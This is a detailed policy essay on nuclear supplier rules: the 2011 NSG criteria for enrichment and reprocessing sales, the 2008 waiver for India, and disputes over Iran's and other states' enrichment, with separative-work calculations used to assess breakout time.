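In February 2004, after the network was exposed, President Bush proposed that members sell no enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state without "full-scale, functioning" plants of its own. He also wanted the leading exporters to guarantee reactor fuel at a reasonable price to states that renounced both technologies.

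The proposed ban on licensed exports by members would not have stopped Khan's network, which had prompted it, because the network was selling stolen designs from a country outside both the NPT and the group. Viski considers an open sale to a newcomer quite unlikely, given that no member had ever completed one. Supporters of a ban could answer that the danger was still to come, because more countries were planning reactors and a state could lawfully import an enrichment or reprocessing plant, run it under inspection and then leave the NPT. That is a reasonable argument for a precaution, but this one would have permanently put most of the group's own members in the lower of two classes.

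Almost every other member objected, according to Hibbs. Some mined uranium and hoped one day to enrich it and sell it at a higher price. Others had no such plans but wanted to keep the option. American officials then made matters worse. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told an NPT meeting in 2004 that the treaty gave no right to enrichment or reprocessing. A later US initiative sorted countries into "fuel-cycle states" and "reactor states", and many of them saw this as an attempt to make their inferior position official.

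Outside the group, the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members are mostly developing countries, rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". The movement was right that Article IV of the NPT makes no exception for enrichment. But the article does not oblige a particular supplier to sell a particular plant, and the suppliers were mostly arguing about what they would sell.

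Few countries agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for offers of fuel. The United States set aside up to 17 tons of highly enriched uranium to be diluted into reactor fuel, on the condition that recipients refrain from enriching and reprocessing. Russia's reserve of 120 tons of low-enriched uranium and the IAEA's fuel bank, which its board approved in December 2010, had no such condition. A government could therefore have some insurance against a cut in supply without giving up enrichment or reprocessing.

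### The draft of 2008

France had suggested in 2004 that members instead be allowed to sell to any state that met a list of criteria. Canada turned the idea into a draft that members discussed for several years. The Bush administration held out for a ban until the spring of 2008, then accepted criteria and asked for three additions. Suppliers would have to deliver plants in a form the buyer could not copy. They would consider whether a sale might lead the buyer's neighbours to want the same technology. They would not sell the technology to a state that had already promised to do without it.

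The accounts by McGoldrick, Hibbs and Viski agree on most of the objections to this package and to the draft that followed it.

| State | Objected to | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Plants that the buyer cannot copy | Might want to buy centrifuges, improve them and compete in the world market | Members left more freedom for new technologies |
| Spain and Switzerland | Plants that the buyer cannot copy | Wanted full access to centrifuge designs if they ever joined Urenco, the European enrichment company | Both came to accept the draft |
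| South Korea | No sales to states that had promised to abstain | Had made such a promise in a 1992 agreement with North Korea | Washington dropped the condition |
| Netherlands | Judging a buyer's motives or its region | Believed that only bad behaviour should disqualify a state | Members removed these tests in 2011 |
| Turkey | The same tests, and plants that the buyer cannot copy | Feared that suppliers would treat it as part of an unstable region | Members removed the tests but kept the limit on copying |
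| Argentina and Brazil | A compulsory Additional Protocol | Had their own joint inspectorate; Brazil also found the protocol intrusive and discriminatory | Members wrote an alternative into the text |
| South Africa | Any condition beyond the NPT, especially the protocol | Considered the protocol voluntary | Members took the protocol off the list of criteria |

The Dutch objection is the hardest to explain by self-interest. The Netherlands is a partner in Urenco and already enriches uranium, so it had little to lose from the tests. It thought a state in good standing should not lose access because a supplier doubted its reasons for wanting it or had concerns about its region.

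By November 2008 members had a "clean text", a draft without the square brackets that diplomats put around disputed wording. It set seven mandatory criteria, which negotiators called "objective". It also included non-mandatory criteria for suppliers to consider, which critics called "subjective", such as whether the buyer had "a credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the plant and whether the sale would harm stability.

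Turkey blocked the text at the annual meetings of 2009 and 2010. In July 2010 the Group of Eight, which included the United States, Russia, France, Britain and Germany, announced that its members would still follow the draft for at least the next year. Turkey lifted its objections early in 2011, which left South Africa as the only holdout. South Africa agreed in June 2011 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands.

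### The text of 2011

Under paragraph 6(a), suppliers should not authorise the sale of an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or of the equipment or technology for one, unless the buyer meets "at least" six criteria. In the edition circulated as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), they are:

1. The buyer belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
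2. The IAEA's board is not considering a report that the buyer has seriously breached its safeguards agreement. The board also has no outstanding demands on the buyer, and inspectors are able to do their work there. The board or the Security Council can clear a state by deciding that there are adequate assurances of its peaceful purposes.
3. The buyer follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
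4. It has an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, keeps safeguards in place permanently and controls any resale.
5. It has promised the supplier to protect the plant to an agreed standard.
6. It is committed to IAEA safety standards and follows the accepted safety conventions.

The second criterion is milder than in the 2008 draft, which would have disqualified a state named in any report from the IAEA's staff to the board. Under the final text, such a report disqualifies a state only while the board is considering it.

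The tests of motive and regional stability are gone. Under paragraph 6(b), suppliers should instead consult the buyer to make sure that the plant is for peaceful purposes, and may weigh "any relevant factors" at their "national discretion". Hibbs concludes that the deletion changed nothing of substance. That is true when the supplier is reluctant, since it can still refuse because the region is unstable. It is less true when the supplier is eager to sell. The 2008 draft required suppliers to consider regional stability, so other members could have asked whether the supplier had done so. Now it can reply that this was a matter for its discretion.

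The wording on the Additional Protocol was harder to settle because neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed a protocol. The two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC, and the 2008 draft accepted such a regional arrangement as a full alternative. Some members and IAEA officials objected because ABACC's inspectors lack the wider rights to information and access that the protocol grants for finding undeclared activities.

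In 2011 the negotiators moved the issue out of the list of criteria and into paragraph 6(c). Under that paragraph, suppliers should sell only to a state that has full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", is implementing suitable safeguards that include a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. Hibbs counts only two such arrangements: Euratom, which covers the European Union, and ABACC, which covers Argentina and Brazil. The negotiators wrote the exception in general terms but made it for Argentina and Brazil.

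ABACC announced within days that the group had recognised its system as an alternative to the protocol. Viski thinks that "pending" implies an expectation that Argentina and Brazil will eventually accept a protocol. But the text sets no deadline, so Brazil can go without one for as long as it likes, and Hibbs found that officials in many supplier states shared Brazil's reading. He also thought it unlikely that any holder of the technology would sell it to either country in the foreseeable future. Since both could already enrich uranium, they had been defending a principle more than trying to secure a purchase.

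### Plants that the buyer cannot copy

Paragraph 7 applies only to enrichment. Suppliers should deliver a plant as a "black box", a working facility whose inner technology stays secret. The supplier provides finished machines and may help run the plant. The buyer learns what its regulators and operators need for safety, but not how to design or manufacture a centrifuge.

These terms apply to any method that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. The concession to Canada lets companies from different countries develop a newer method together and share what they learn, but they come under the same terms before they deploy a prototype. A separate clause lets the partners in a joint enrichment company share the technology with each other, so Urenco's owners could continue as before.

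Negotiators also tightened the limit on enrichment. Under the old guidelines, a supplier could consent to enrichment above 20%. Suppliers should now seek a legally binding promise that the buyer will never exceed that level, and should design the plant to make exceeding it as difficult as possible.

Sealed supply was already common when Turkey and Canada objected to it. Russia sold centrifuge plants to China this way, and Urenco's technology went to plants in the United States and France on similar terms. All three buyers have nuclear weapons, so preventing a new arsenal cannot have been the sellers' main concern. They also had trade secrets to protect. A newcomer offered the same terms is therefore not necessarily being singled out, although the United States, France and China could rely on their own knowledge of enrichment.

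A sealed plant makes it harder for the buyer to build a second one in secret. It gives less protection if the buyer's government seizes the plant, expels the supplier's staff and feeds reactor-grade uranium back through the machines. Without spare parts or manufacturing knowledge the plant would probably deteriorate, but it might run long enough to produce material for a weapon. Some machinery is also harder to seal. McGoldrick notes that an Australian laser process could not easily be sealed because the operator has to tend the lasers constantly.

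### Whether objective criteria remove discrimination

The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Suppliers Rules a Net Plus* calls the 2011 rules "country neutral". The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* similarly welcomed criteria that any nation "in good standing" could meet. Canada, India and China make a good test of these claims, because all three have large nuclear programmes and paragraph 6 treats each differently.

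Canada can qualify to buy under the six criteria. It already meets four, since it belongs to the NPT, has no safeguards dispute with the IAEA, follows the group's guidelines and accepts the safety conventions. It could settle the other two, the agreement with the supplier and the promise of physical protection, while negotiating a purchase. Bush's proposal would have barred Canada from buying for as long as it lacked a full-scale plant, so using criteria instead did make a difference. But suppliers don't have to sell to a country that qualifies. Even if Turkey meets the same six criteria, each supplier can use its national discretion to refuse a sale because it considers the region too dangerous.

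India fails the first criterion because it is outside the NPT. The waiver that members gave it in 2008 did not change this, since it left sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology subject to paragraphs 6 and 7. Good behaviour would not help India meet the criterion, because it missed the treaty's cutoff date, as Israel did, and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. The criterion is worded neutrally, but its reference to the NPT applies that cutoff date to India. Iran, by contrast, belonged to the treaty in 2011 but failed the second criterion because of its dispute with the IAEA's board. It could in principle have fixed this by satisfying the board.

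Hibbs gives two further reasons why India was ineligible. India lacks full-scope safeguards, which paragraph 6(c) requires. More than one member also had active denial notifications against Indian organisations, although the text treats these as grounds for special restraint, not an automatic bar.

The requirements of paragraph 6 do not apply to China, because the guidelines cover sales "to any non-nuclear-weapon State" and China is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. It could therefore buy Russian centrifuge plants even though it has no full-scope safeguards and would not otherwise have qualified. The IAEA inspects one of the Russian-built plants, at Shaanxi, but had chosen not to inspect the other, at Lanzhou, when McGoldrick wrote. China and India both have nuclear weapons and keep some of their nuclear material away from inspectors, but the guidelines treat them differently because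 China tested a weapon before 1967.

Non-nuclear-weapon states that already enrich, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, have a less obvious advantage. They would have to meet the criteria in paragraph 6 to import a plant, but not to run the plants they have, because the paragraph applies only to sales. If one of them later fell into a dispute with the IAEA, it would lose its eligibility to buy but would keep its centrifuges.

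## India as outsider and as exception

The NPT classes India as a non-nuclear-weapon state, although India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power in 1998. Suppliers restricted nuclear trade with India for most of the 34 years after the 1974 explosion. In 2008 they exempted India from their main condition of sale, which they have not done for any other country outside the treaty.

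### India's case against the treaty

At the 1965 disarmament talks, Indian delegates proposed a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to make any. The nuclear powers would promise not to hand over weapons or the technology for them, not to attack countries that had none, and to make tangible progress towards disarmament, including a test ban and a freeze on production. The United Nations would protect any country under nuclear threat.

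The 1968 treaty made the first promise binding but reduced disarmament to a duty to negotiate. It contained no guarantee of protection, which India badly wanted because China had attacked it in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Indian diplomats also objected that the treaty barred only non-nuclear countries from carrying out their own "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

A few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, restated the case in *Foreign Affairs*. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) argued that all countries' security interests are equally legitimate. Singh asked why nuclear weapons are dangerous in Indian hands if they make the five recognised powers safer. He wanted either universal disarmament or a single standard of security for all countries.

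Much of the essay explains why India acted when it did. In Singh's account, India could live with an unused option to build weapons as long as the treaty had not made the five arsenals permanent, and the indefinite extension of 1995 ended that. A year later, negotiators wrote the test-ban treaty so that it could not enter into force without India and 43 other named states, which Singh considered coercive. China, meanwhile, was helping Pakistan's weapons programme and paid no penalty for it. (Singh calls this a violation of the NPT, but China joined the treaty only in 1992, and some of its most important help came earlier.)

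Singh's complaint about unequal rights is hard to answer because the treaty's text supports it. His security argument is weaker, because it would justify a bomb for any country with a nuclear-armed rival and no nuclear-armed ally, including Pakistan, which tested two weeks after India. Singh accepted that Pakistan was now a nuclear-weapon state too. He also named Africa as the other region without nuclear protection, yet African governments had signed a treaty in 1996 to keep their continent free of nuclear weapons. The Chinese threat was by then 34 years old, so it cannot by itself explain the timing of India's tests. Vajpayee's party had long wanted the bomb and ordered the tests within weeks of taking office, though Singh denied any electoral motive.

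He also claimed that India broke no agreement in 1974, but the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* says the explosion broke promises to Canada and the United States to use their supplies only for peaceful purposes. India defended the explosion as peaceful. Singh's essay weakens that defence by treating 1974 as proof of a weapons capability that India then "validated" in 1998.

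### What refusal did to India

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the 1974 explosion and ended it in 1976. Canadian engineers had been helping to build a second power reactor in Rajasthan, which India had to finish alone and could not bring into service until 1981. Indian designers then adapted the Canadian model and kept building it at roughly its original size, about 220 megawatts. Their first larger reactor, of 540 megawatts, started up in 2005, when Canada had been running units of nearly 900 megawatts for more than a decade.

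In 1963 the United States promised to supply enriched fuel for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. A 1978 US law made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, and India refused to accept them. Congress narrowly allowed a last shipment in 1980. Tarapur kept running, first on fuel that France supplied with American consent and later on fuel bought from China and Russia.

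Indian planners had hoped for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 and got about 2,700. Foreign refusals to supply India explain only part of the gap, because money was also short and Indian manufacturers were still learning. After suppliers adopted the full-scope rule in 1992, India also had trouble importing uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at around half their capacity because they lacked fuel.

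The weapons programme suffered much less. A fleet of power reactors uses hundreds of tonnes of uranium a year, while a bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium. India could get the plutonium from two research reactors that inspectors had no access to: Cirus, which Canada had supplied, and a larger one India built itself and started in 1985.

Refusal had a similar effect in rocketry. In 1991 India's space agency arranged to buy Soviet cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and can lift heavy satellites, and the technology to make them. The United States considered the sale a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group for missiles, and imposed sanctions on both the buyer and the seller in 1992. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines without the technology, an arrangement much like the sealed enrichment plants that nuclear suppliers later favoured. India's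 first flight of its own cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and a later flight succeeded in January 2014.

The refusal therefore delayed India's satellite programme by perhaps a decade or more. It did little to slow Indian missile development, because liquid hydrogen is a poor fuel for a weapon that must be kept ready to launch, and India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel. India tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres in 2012, before it had a working cryogenic engine.

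### How India got its exception

The United States imposed sanctions on India for the 1998 tests, but President Clinton had lifted most of them by November 1999, according to congressional testimony by Jaishankar (2025). On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would restore full civil nuclear trade. The US government wanted India as a strategic partner in Asia, and American companies wanted to sell it reactors. Congress changed US law in 2006, and the two governments then had to persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow the trade.

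India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. Of its 22 power reactors, some still under construction, it listed 14 as civilian and open to permanent safeguards. Six of the 14 were already under inspection or due for it because a foreign supplier had insisted, so the plan added eight. The remaining eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did the weapons complex and the breeder reactors, which make plutonium as they run. India also agreed to shut down Cirus, one of its two sources of plutonium for weapons.

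Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, defends this arrangement as the only one available, since India would not give up its arsenal to join the NPT. The separation plan kept the weapons complex apart and opened the rest to inspectors. Because India promised that all future power reactors would be civilian, Srivastava expected about 90% of its facilities to come under safeguards eventually.

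Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, all small suppliers, disliked the American draft. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, and an outright ban on selling it enrichment or reprocessing technology. All six had accepted inspection of their entire nuclear programmes, and the NPT's members had endorsed such inspection as a condition for trade in 1995. Several also had no reactor industry and nothing to gain from Indian orders. France, by contrast, was waiting to build six reactors in India, and Russia was waiting to build four more.

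When the 45 members met in Vienna on 4 September 2008, more than a dozen governments objected, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US-India nuclear agreement approved by 45-nation group*. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, helped reduce that number by issuing a statement on 5 September that reaffirmed India's voluntary halt to testing and its other commitments. India would not let the group include the statement in its decision, so members settled for a reference to it and assurances that nobody currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment.

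By late that night only China, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were still holding out. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) quotes an Indian official as saying that none of them "wanted to be the last man standing". American and Indian officials therefore pressed each government separately. China gave way first, reportedly after Bush telephoned President Hu Jintao, and New Zealand last. A European diplomat told Varadarajan that several governments had been "leaned on at the highest levels". The consensus rule is supposed to protect every member's right to refuse, but here a few small countries faced blame for blocking something Washington badly wanted.

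*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lets the group's members sell India trigger-list items for use in its safeguarded civilian plants, without requiring full-scope safeguards. It notes India's voluntary halt to nuclear tests but does not require trade to end if India tests again. If a member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the group meets to discuss them. India's government called the waiver "clean", while New Zealand declared that a test would make it "null and void". Lewis (2008), a non-proliferation specialist, observed that one side must be wrong.

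In practice, a single government friendly to India could stop the Nuclear Suppliers Group from ending trade with the country, but each supplier could still end its own. US law requires the US government to do so after an Indian nuclear test unless the president intervenes.

### What the suppliers got for it

India's record since then is fairly good, measured against what it promised.

| India's undertaking | Record |
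|---|---|
| Put 14 power reactors under permanent safeguards | India finished doing so in 2014 |
| Accept an Additional Protocol | In force since 2014, but narrower than the standard version and confined to civilian work |
| Refrain from testing | No test since May 1998; India keeps its right to resume |
| Not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | No known transfer |
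| Match the suppliers' export controls | India adopted the group's lists and later joined the three other main export-control groups |
| Work towards a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | Negotiations have not begun, and India still produces such material |

But most of these undertakings repeated existing Indian policy, and none limited the arsenal. Kimball (2008), who heads the Arms Control Association, called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He argued that imported fuel for power stations would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would respond in kind.

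In 2008 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads and Pakistan about 60. It now puts the totals at 190 and 170, as reported in Business Today's *India expands nuclear edge over Pakistan; China races ahead in warhead buildup* (2026). This growth fits Kimball's prediction but does not show that the waiver caused it. India's weapons reactors needed only a small share of its uranium even before 2008, so the shortage had limited its power stations rather than its weapons production. Pakistan, which had no waiver and was already expanding its plutonium production, built warheads at nearly the same pace.

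The diplomatic harm is clearer. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a fissile-material treaty, partly on the ground that the waiver lets India build up its stocks faster. Suppliers might have avoided this by requiring India to stop producing material for weapons. Germany said after the vote that it expected India to do so, but no one made it a condition. India might well have refused, in which case the choice in 2008 was between bringing eight more reactors under inspection and continuing to refuse trade, which had not prevented the bomb. If so, the waiver was a reasonable trade for the suppliers, but it seriously weakened the rule they had applied since 1992, because India obtained civil trade while keeping its arsenal and, apart from Cirus, the plants that supplied it.

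The commercial gains have been uneven. India can now import uranium, and Russia is building the additional reactors it wanted to sell. American and French reactor projects made little progress, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to liability for accidents. *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Namibia agreed in 2009 to sell India uranium but has not delivered any because of its obligations under Africa's nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not waive. Some American restrictions also outlasted the policy behind them. In January 2025 the White House was still announcing steps to take Indian nuclear organisations off an export blacklist (*The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership*, 2025).

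### Pakistan's claim and India's blocked application

Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and did not get it, but it bought reactors from China anyway. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and maintained that further sales to Pakistan fell under an agreement it had made before joining. The United States objected that China had not declared those later reactors when it joined, but other members had no means of stopping the work. Pakistan now runs six Chinese-built power reactors, all under safeguards, and construction of a seventh began at the end of 2024. The lack of a waiver has denied Pakistan a choice of supplier and some prestige, but it has not prevented the country from obtaining nuclear power.

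India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied days later. The waiver already let India buy nuclear goods from the group's members, but it gave India only a right to be consulted about rule changes. As a member, India could veto those changes. It could also veto Pakistan's admission, which is one reason Pakistan wants the group to consider both applications together.

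World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports that the members took no decision at their Seoul meeting that June and agreed to keep discussing how countries outside the NPT might take part. China insists on rules for all such countries before the group considers any one of them. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, among others, also had doubts about admitting a country outside the treaty. American pressure worked less well than in 2008 because China was now willing to be seen blocking India, and the smaller countries could leave open opposition to China. A decade later India is still seeking votes. The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports that Slovakia promised its support in June 2026.

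Parekh points out that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group treat belonging to the NPT as a factor to consider, not a fixed requirement, and that France took part in the group for years before it joined the treaty in 1992. The French precedent is weaker than it looks, because France had tested before 1967 and could join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state whenever it liked. Parekh's better argument is that India has not spread nuclear technology, whereas A.Q. Khan sold Pakistan's centrifuge designs to three countries.

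That is a sensible ground for treating the two applicants differently, but Jaswant Singh argued something else in 1998. He objected to a system in which the recognised powers decided whose weapons were legitimate. India now asks the suppliers to make that judgement in its favour, and Pakistan now makes India's old demand for a single standard. Indian diplomats still use the older language as well. IANS's *India reaffirms commitment to nuclear weapons-free world at UN meeting* (2026) reports that an Indian official told the United Nations in September 2026 that India remained committed to eliminating all nuclear weapons.

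In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had recently chaired the group, circulated a draft common standard. It listed nine commitments for any applicant outside the treaty, along with an understanding that one such country would not block another's application. India had already met most of the commitments, and critics complained that Pakistan could soon do the same. Members did not adopt the draft. Israel, the third country never to have signed the NPT, had proposed its own general criteria for nuclear trade in 2007, while the Indian exemption was under discussion, but the suppliers did not adopt those either.

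India can buy a reactor while keeping eight of its existing reactors and its weapons complex closed to inspectors. No non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT may do this, yet the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told this year's NPT review conference that it applies "a common, non-discriminatory standard" to nuclear transfers. No party has left the treaty to seek India's terms, and one that tried would need every supplier's consent.

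## Who may enrich uranium: Iran, the Emirates, South Korea and Saudi Arabia

The supplier group's guidelines cover sales, but governments have decided country by country whether a state may build an enrichment plant from its own designs or stolen ones. Iran built centrifuges from smuggled designs, and the Security Council has demanded that it stop using them. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States never to enrich. South Korea has spent years asking the United States for more freedom to enrich, and in July 2026 Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that may lead to an American-built enrichment plant there.

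### Why a cap on the level is not enough

Much of the bargaining has been over the percentage of uranium-235, which is a poor guide to how close a state is to a weapon. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in feed and splits it into an enriched product and a depleted waste. Each kilogram of uranium has a value that depends on its share *x* of uranium-235:

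V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

The work equals the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the feed. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium therefore takes about 193 separative work units (SWU) if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. An operator who stops at a lower enrichment level has already done most of that work.

| Level | Why it matters here | Share of the work to 90% already done |
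|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Cap in the 2015 Iran agreement | 73% |
| 5% | First cap in the Saudi agreement | 78% |
| 20% | Upper limit for Saudi Arabia and South Korea | 92% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock in 2025 | 98% |

The early steps take so much work because the plant has to process so much uranium-238. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% requires about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, but only 27 kilograms of uranium already at 4%, or less than five kilograms at 20%. The Arms Control Association (2026) describes getting to 20% as "the significant majority" of the work.

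A plant that fuels one large power reactor performs roughly 100,000 SWU a year. If the operator fed the plant's 4% enriched uranium back in, the plant could do the remaining work for one device, about 1,400 SWU, in five days. Rearranging the centrifuges would take more time, but a government could observe a 5% enrichment cap for years and still be weeks from weapon-grade uranium. A cap therefore does little without limits on the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile.

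### Iran's claim to a right

An Iranian opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and reported the case to the Security Council in early 2006.

Iran argued that the NPT forbids only weapons, and that the right to nuclear energy in Article IV includes making the fuel. American officials gave two different replies. One, which the Arms Control Association describes as a long-standing US position, was that Article IV contains no right to enrich or reprocess. The other was that only states that comply with the treaty have such a right, so Iran had forfeited any it had.

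The first reply is hard to reconcile with practice, since Japan, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states and nobody claims that they need special permission under the treaty. The second reply is stronger but incomplete. Article IV makes the right conditional on the articles that ban weapons, while the 2005 finding concerned inspection, which Article III covers. It therefore also depends on evidence that Iran was working on a bomb. The IAEA provided some in December 2015, when it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003.

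By then the Security Council had made much of the argument legally irrelevant. Resolution 1696 of July 2006 demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, and Resolution 1737 added sanctions that December. Under the UN Charter, a binding demand from the Council overrides a state's rights under other treaties. Iran called the resolutions unlawful and kept adding centrifuges, going from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013.

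Iranian officials also say that they cannot rely on foreign suppliers. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent the project $1 billion. The revolutionary government abandoned most of the nuclear programme and later asked for its uranium, but never received any. Mills (2026), in *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal*, notes that Iran still cites Eurodif as its reason for distrusting enrichment abroad. Even so, Iran's enrichment plants have never replaced a foreign supplier. Its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

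### The agreement of 2015

In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany) reached an interim deal. Iran's president said the deal recognised a right to enrich, and the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said it did not. The final agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, left the dispute unresolved. It states that Iran will "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" but not whether that right includes enrichment, and then sets out in detail how much Iran may enrich.

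| Limit in the text | Duration | Would have ended about |
|---|---|---|
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years | 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) at that level | 15 years | 2031 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, all of the oldest type | 10 years | 2026 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant | 15 years | 2031 |
| No reprocessing | 15 years | 2031 |
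| IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | 2041 |

The first three limits depend on one another. Each of Iran's oldest centrifuges performs about 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 perform roughly 4,600. Producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one device from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, or 4,400 if the operator also uses up the permitted stockpile. Iran would therefore have needed about a year, the margin American negotiators said they wanted. If the agreement had capped only the enrichment level, Iran could have run all 19,000 centrifuges and stored unlimited reactor-grade uranium, and by the same calculation it would have needed about a month.

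Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol in return for relief from nuclear sanctions. The negotiators deliberately set the main limits to expire while Iran still had its centrifuges, and critics objected to this. Under the text, Iran will eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, and none of its special restrictions sets a precedent for other states. Permanent limits would have given Iran a lower status than other non-nuclear-weapon states, which it had refused to accept during nine years of sanctions.

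President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them one at a time. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching to 60%. The agreement had restrained Iran for roughly as long as Iran received sanctions relief.

### Strikes, sanctions and the end of inspection

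On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American bombers struck on 22 June. Inspectors had by then recorded 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency estimates that this could supply up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Enriching the whole stock to weapons grade would take about 1,200 separative work units (SWU), or three months' work for the 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 agreement allowed.

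Britain, France and Germany then used a clause that let any participant bring back the old UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, but most of the Council thought it had lost the right by leaving the deal. The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, along with the demand that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the move was valid. In November the IAEA's board demanded information about the stockpile, and Iran responded by cancelling a preliminary understanding on inspections reached in Cairo two months earlier, according to Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear Inspections* (2025).

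A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war brought further attacks on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

No outside body has confirmed any enrichment in Iran since June 2025. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited. The agency told its members in November that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

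Inspectors have worked only at Bushehr since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. At the IAEA's November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspection could resume only after the fighting ended and Iran received guarantees against further attack. The four Western governments are right on the law, because Iran's safeguards agreement has no exception for war. But Iran has a practical reason to hesitate. The attackers struck plants that inspectors had been visiting, and a report on what survived would help anyone planning another strike.

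Iran was still a party to the NPT in mid-November. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the treaty. The attacks probably destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich. They also ended the IAEA's monthly checks on Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, and nobody outside Iran can now say where all of it is.

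### What Washington asks of its partners

American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country without a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires it. The act sets nine conditions, including that a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept full-scope safeguards and get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material that came from the United States or was produced with American equipment. The United States can demand the material and equipment back if the country explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement.

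These consent rights cover spent fuel for as long as it exists, but they don't cover uranium and machines with no American connection. To restrict the use of those, the United States needs the other country to promise not to enrich or reprocess at all, which American officials call the "gold standard". The Carnegie Endowment counts 26 agreements in force, and only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan contain the promise.

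The Emirates made a binding commitment in 2009 not to enrich uranium. They had no enrichment plant to give up, had already announced in 2008 that they would not build one, and wanted reactors quickly. A South Korean consortium later built four reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

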